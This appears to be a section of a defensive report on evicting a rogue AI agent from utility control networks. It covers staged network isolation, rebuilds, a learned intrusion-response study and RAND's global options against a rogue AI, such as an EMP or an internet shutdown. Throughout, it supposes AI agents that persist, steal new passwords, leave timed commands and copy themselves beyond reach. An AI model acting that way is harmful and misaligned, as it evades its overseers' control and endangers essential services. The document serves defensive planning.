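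| Strong logins and controlled supplier access | Entry, and survival through stolen passwords | Remote | Moderate: Monterrey and Booz Allen's test of 18 models |
| List of permitted programs | Somewhere to run | Resident, and software left by a remote agent | Moderate: sound in principle, weak against living off the land |
| PLC key switches and program checks | Survival inside a controller | Any agent that alters a PLC's program | Moderate: TRITON, but set points stay open to change |
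| Safety systems and mechanical limits | None, but they limit harm | All three | Strong against excess pressure or level, weak against lost supply |
| AI companies' monitoring and account closures | Somewhere to run | Remote, on a company's own service | Moderate: companies' own reports; no effect on private copies of open-weight models |
| Decoys | Remaining unnoticed | Remote or resident, while exploring | Weak: the seller's own two-hour tests |

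## How would an agent be removed while the power stays on?

A utility would cut the control network off from everything outside it, keep the plant running on local automation or by hand, and rebuild the suspect machines from clean copies. The power can stay on because PLCs and protective relays work on site and don't need a constant connection to the office network. But the full job can take weeks, and many utilities would struggle to run that long without their usual systems.

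Operators can rarely switch off control equipment, wipe it and return it to service the next day, as a technician could with a compromised office laptop. SANS explains that they have to check the state of each device and coordinate with safety staff before restarting a substation or production line. Controllers also keep few records, and resetting one can erase them, as happened at the smaller Polish heat plant. The utility may have no spare for a 15-year-old controller, or no copy of its program that it knows is clean.

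### Confirming that there is an agent

Staff first have to find out whether a strange event is an intrusion and how far the intrusion has spread. Watching the intruder helps, and federal investigators did so at Littleton for about a month. That would be riskier with an agent that can get from the edge of a network to the controllers in minutes. Responders should copy a suspect server's memory before restarting it, because a restart would erase any model running there.

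A utility also needs to know whose agent it is, because the agent's developer may be able to shut it down. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played a US government committee responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

A reasonable suspicion can be enough for the utility to start isolating its network, because the early steps disrupt little. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its international partners advised operators to isolate their networks in steps, and to decide beforehand what would trigger each one. The directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, which announced the guidance, lists advanced AI among the reasons to prepare.

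### Isolating the control network

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The right-hand column adds what each step would probably do to an AI agent:

| Step | What the company cuts | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for staff working remotely | Stops an agent using a stolen remote login |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own offices | Stops an agent working from an office computer |
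| 3 | All connections between OT and other networks | Cuts most links to a remote agent |
| 4 | Less important connections to other OT networks | Limits spread between control networks |
| 5 | Everything else | Leaves only what is already inside |

The last step, full isolation, is drastic. An Australian official quoted in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* called it "probably the last measure of resilience", but the agencies still want every plan to include it.

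Isolating the control network can cause an outage if it depends on something on the office network. For example, if operators log in through a server that also handles office accounts, cutting the link could lock them out of their screens. The agencies list other shared services that cause similar trouble, including clocks, backups and the machines that host virtual servers. They recommend keeping a printed copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since testing one system may not reveal every dependency.

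A grid or water company with hundreds of remote sites may not be able to isolate itself physically, because its commands travel over a telephone company's lines. The agencies advise these operators to treat those lines as hostile and to encrypt the traffic with dedicated devices.

Staff also have to check that the isolation works. The agencies recommend inspecting the routes that network equipment uses and repeatedly testing whether either side can still reach the other. These checks could miss an undocumented modem, so staff may also have to visit the sites.

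An isolated network gradually weakens in other ways. Its software goes without updates, outside experts can see less of it, and staff carry data in on USB sticks. The computers that check those sticks for malware may be out of date too.

### Running without the outside world

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) asks operators to be able to maintain critical services in isolation for three months. In May 2026, CISA similarly called for plans to operate in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

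Isolated operation demands less of staff than fully manual operation, which only 15% of respondents in the survey said they could fully sustain for more than 48 hours. In an isolated water works, the PLCs still fill the tank and the operator can still see its level. Staff have to take over only the tasks that relied on outside connections, such as sending figures to the billing office or arranging output with a neighbouring utility. They have to run the plant fully by hand if they no longer trust the PLCs or the SCADA server.

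Ukrainian distributors ran substations by hand for more than two months after the 2015 attack, but a more automated grid might lack the equipment and skills to do the same.

A utility in this position may not be able to supply everyone normally, so the agencies suggest that it identify critical customers in advance, such as lifeline services and military sites, and set a supply target for them in megawatts or gallons a day. Staff then know which equipment they must keep running and which they can take out of service to rebuild.

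### Rebuilding and replacing passwords

The Australian guidance recommends a complete rebuild when operators have little confidence that they have evicted an intruder. To rebuild, they need tested, offline copies of each device's firmware and configuration, and spare equipment stored where staff can reach it quickly.

If an agent entered nine months ago, last month's backup may contain the agent's files or its changes to a controller's program. The utility needs a backup from before the intrusion, or clean software from the manufacturer and an engineer who can reconfigure it. An old backup may lack legitimate changes, such as a new pump's settings, so someone has to compare it with the plant's current setup before loading it.

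Where a control room has two SCADA servers, staff can rebuild one while the other runs the plant. They have to keep the rebuilt server disconnected from the suspect one, or the agent may spread back to it. If staff change passwords while the agent is still inside, it may steal the new ones, as Volt Typhoon did for years. It is safer to issue new passwords and keys from rebuilt machines and cancel all the old ones together, including those of suppliers. An isolated plant can do this only if it has its own login system.

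In the 2025 SANS survey, organisations contained 55% of incidents within 48 hours, but full recovery took longer. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that 22% of incidents took two to seven days to remediate fully and 19% took over a month. Hoffman's *Don't Just Detect, Restore* adds that some took many months. The sample is small, so the true share above a month could easily be anywhere from 12% to 30%.

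POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article contributed by the equipment maker Siemens Energy, says utilities take months to recover. That is too pessimistic for the average incident in the survey, but it may be about right for a hidden agent, because the utility might have to rebuild every server and check every controller.

Recovery would also be slower if an agent had entered many utilities at once. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that in a crisis, operators will compete for the same suppliers and incident responders. A utility that depends on one outside engineer to program its PLCs might have to wait behind 30 other customers.

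Before reconnecting, staff should install the updates the network missed. They can then reopen connections one at a time, watching each for a while before opening the next. The rebuild also lets the utility record a new baseline of normal traffic, which should contain none of the intruder's connections.

### What each form of agent would require

The third isolation step may be enough to end a remote agent's control of the plant, giving the utility more time to investigate. But cutting the link doesn't undo the agent's earlier changes. The agent could leave behind a wrong setting or a timed command, as the intruders in Ukraine did. It could also return by another route, so the utility has to find out how it got in.

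A resident agent keeps running after the network is isolated. Staff can narrow the search, because only servers and workstations have enough memory for a capable model. Rebuilding those machines should remove the model itself, but other computers may hold small programs or copied passwords that would help it return. If staff inspect *n* machines and have an independent chance *m* of overlooking something on each infected one, and all are infected, the chance that something remains is

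1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If 40 machines are infected and the chance of a mistake on each is 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is 33%. This example is deliberately severe, but it shows why carefully searching each machine can be less reliable than rebuilding all of them.

An installed agent may be the hardest kind to do without, even though it is the easiest to find. If it only advises people, the utility can close its account in a minute. If it controls equipment, operators or other automation must take over first. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, operators would have to go back to adjusting the valves by hand, which is tedious but possible. A grid operator that relied on an agent for hundreds of decisions an hour might have to keep it running, perhaps with tighter limits on what it could change, while engineers restored the older automation.

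### Letting software decide when to restart

People may respond too slowly to an agent that acts within minutes, so researchers are testing software that responds automatically. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained such a program at KTH, a university in Stockholm. They tested it on a software replica of a small plant with two operator stations, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. In the test, an attacker started in the office network and tried to tamper with the tanks.

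Every 30 seconds, the program received a count of the data packets crossing between the sections of the network and a count for each of the three computers and two PLCs. It did not receive the packets' contents. It could then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset rebooted the machine and changed its address and passwords, which could briefly interrupt the process.

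The program learned by trial and error in a simulation, trying to keep its total penalty low. The penalty was 10 points for every 30-second period that a tank was under the attacker's influence, 3 points for resetting a process and 2 for resetting a computer. Le and Stadler calculated that they would need about 100 million measurements to learn how traffic looks in every possible situation, which would take a century at 30 seconds each. They instead collected 40,000 over 14 days and assumed that the traffic depended only on what the attacker was doing at that moment.

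In the simulation, the best version of the defender kept 500 running guesses about how far the attacker had got. Against three scripted attackers, one of which avoided machines the defender had just reset, it did nearly as well as a program that could see everything. It also beat a simpler rule that reset a machine whenever the expected damage passed a threshold. But Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that its guesses rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. A utility would not have such a model for an unfamiliar AI agent.

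The simpler rule makes the risk of a wrong decision easy to see. If *p* is the chance that a process is compromised, *L* the cost of leaving it so for one period and *R* the cost of a restart, the rule restarts it when

*p* > *R* ÷ *L*

With the study's penalties, the threshold is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, so the rule could restart a process that was 69% likely to be healthy. This may be sensible for a small water tank, but a needless restart of a turbine is much worse. If the penalty for that were 9 points, the threshold would be 90%. A program that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so even if only 0.1% of them were needless restarts, the plant would have about three a day.

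Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet accounted for operational safety or tested whether the program works on other plants and attacks. They plan to try it on industrial equipment. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues tested a similar idea on a general computer network in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). The program had to protect machines without making them unavailable too often. Their trained agents outperformed a hand-written policy and came closest to human operators.

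For now, such software looks more useful in a control network for advising engineers than for restarting machines. Pogorelec suggests a display that shows the probability that an attacker has taken over each machine. An engineer could then decide whether the plant could do without a suspect machine for ten minutes.

### RAND's options for a global emergency

No utility could remove an agent that had copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It considers them only for an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to humanity or the US government.

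One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics the AI runs on. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. The attack might still fail, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts it to about a tenth, and data centres may be similarly shielded.

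The pulse would probably harm the grid more than the AI, because long wires pick up more of it than short ones. A slower part of the pulse could do catastrophic damage to transmission and distribution equipment, and people would then have to fight whatever remained of the AI without reliable electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer reasonably concludes that this may not be a viable option.

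Shutting down the internet would damage less equipment, but it would be difficult. The United States could try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters there. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes that carry traffic between networks would require control of many foreign companies. Physically cutting the connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and traffic could still take other paths.

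Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and it would not affect an agent already inside a power station. Utilities would lose any remote monitoring, supplier support and coordination that depended on the internet. Vermeer expects severe disruption to industrial control systems unless operators prepare. A utility that can run in isolation for three months would suffer much less, so preparing to remove an agent from one plant would also make an internet shutdown less disruptive.

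The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, while others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them as well. They would be especially risky in a control room, where a program that used up a SCADA server's capacity could freeze the operators' screens even if no rogue agent was there.

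Vermeer left local measures out of his analysis, but he mentions that authorities might cut power to a group of data centres or a region instead of using a nuclear pulse. Grid operators could do this without destroying equipment, and they could reverse it. But a regional cut would leave homes and hospitals without mains power, and copies of the AI elsewhere would keep running.
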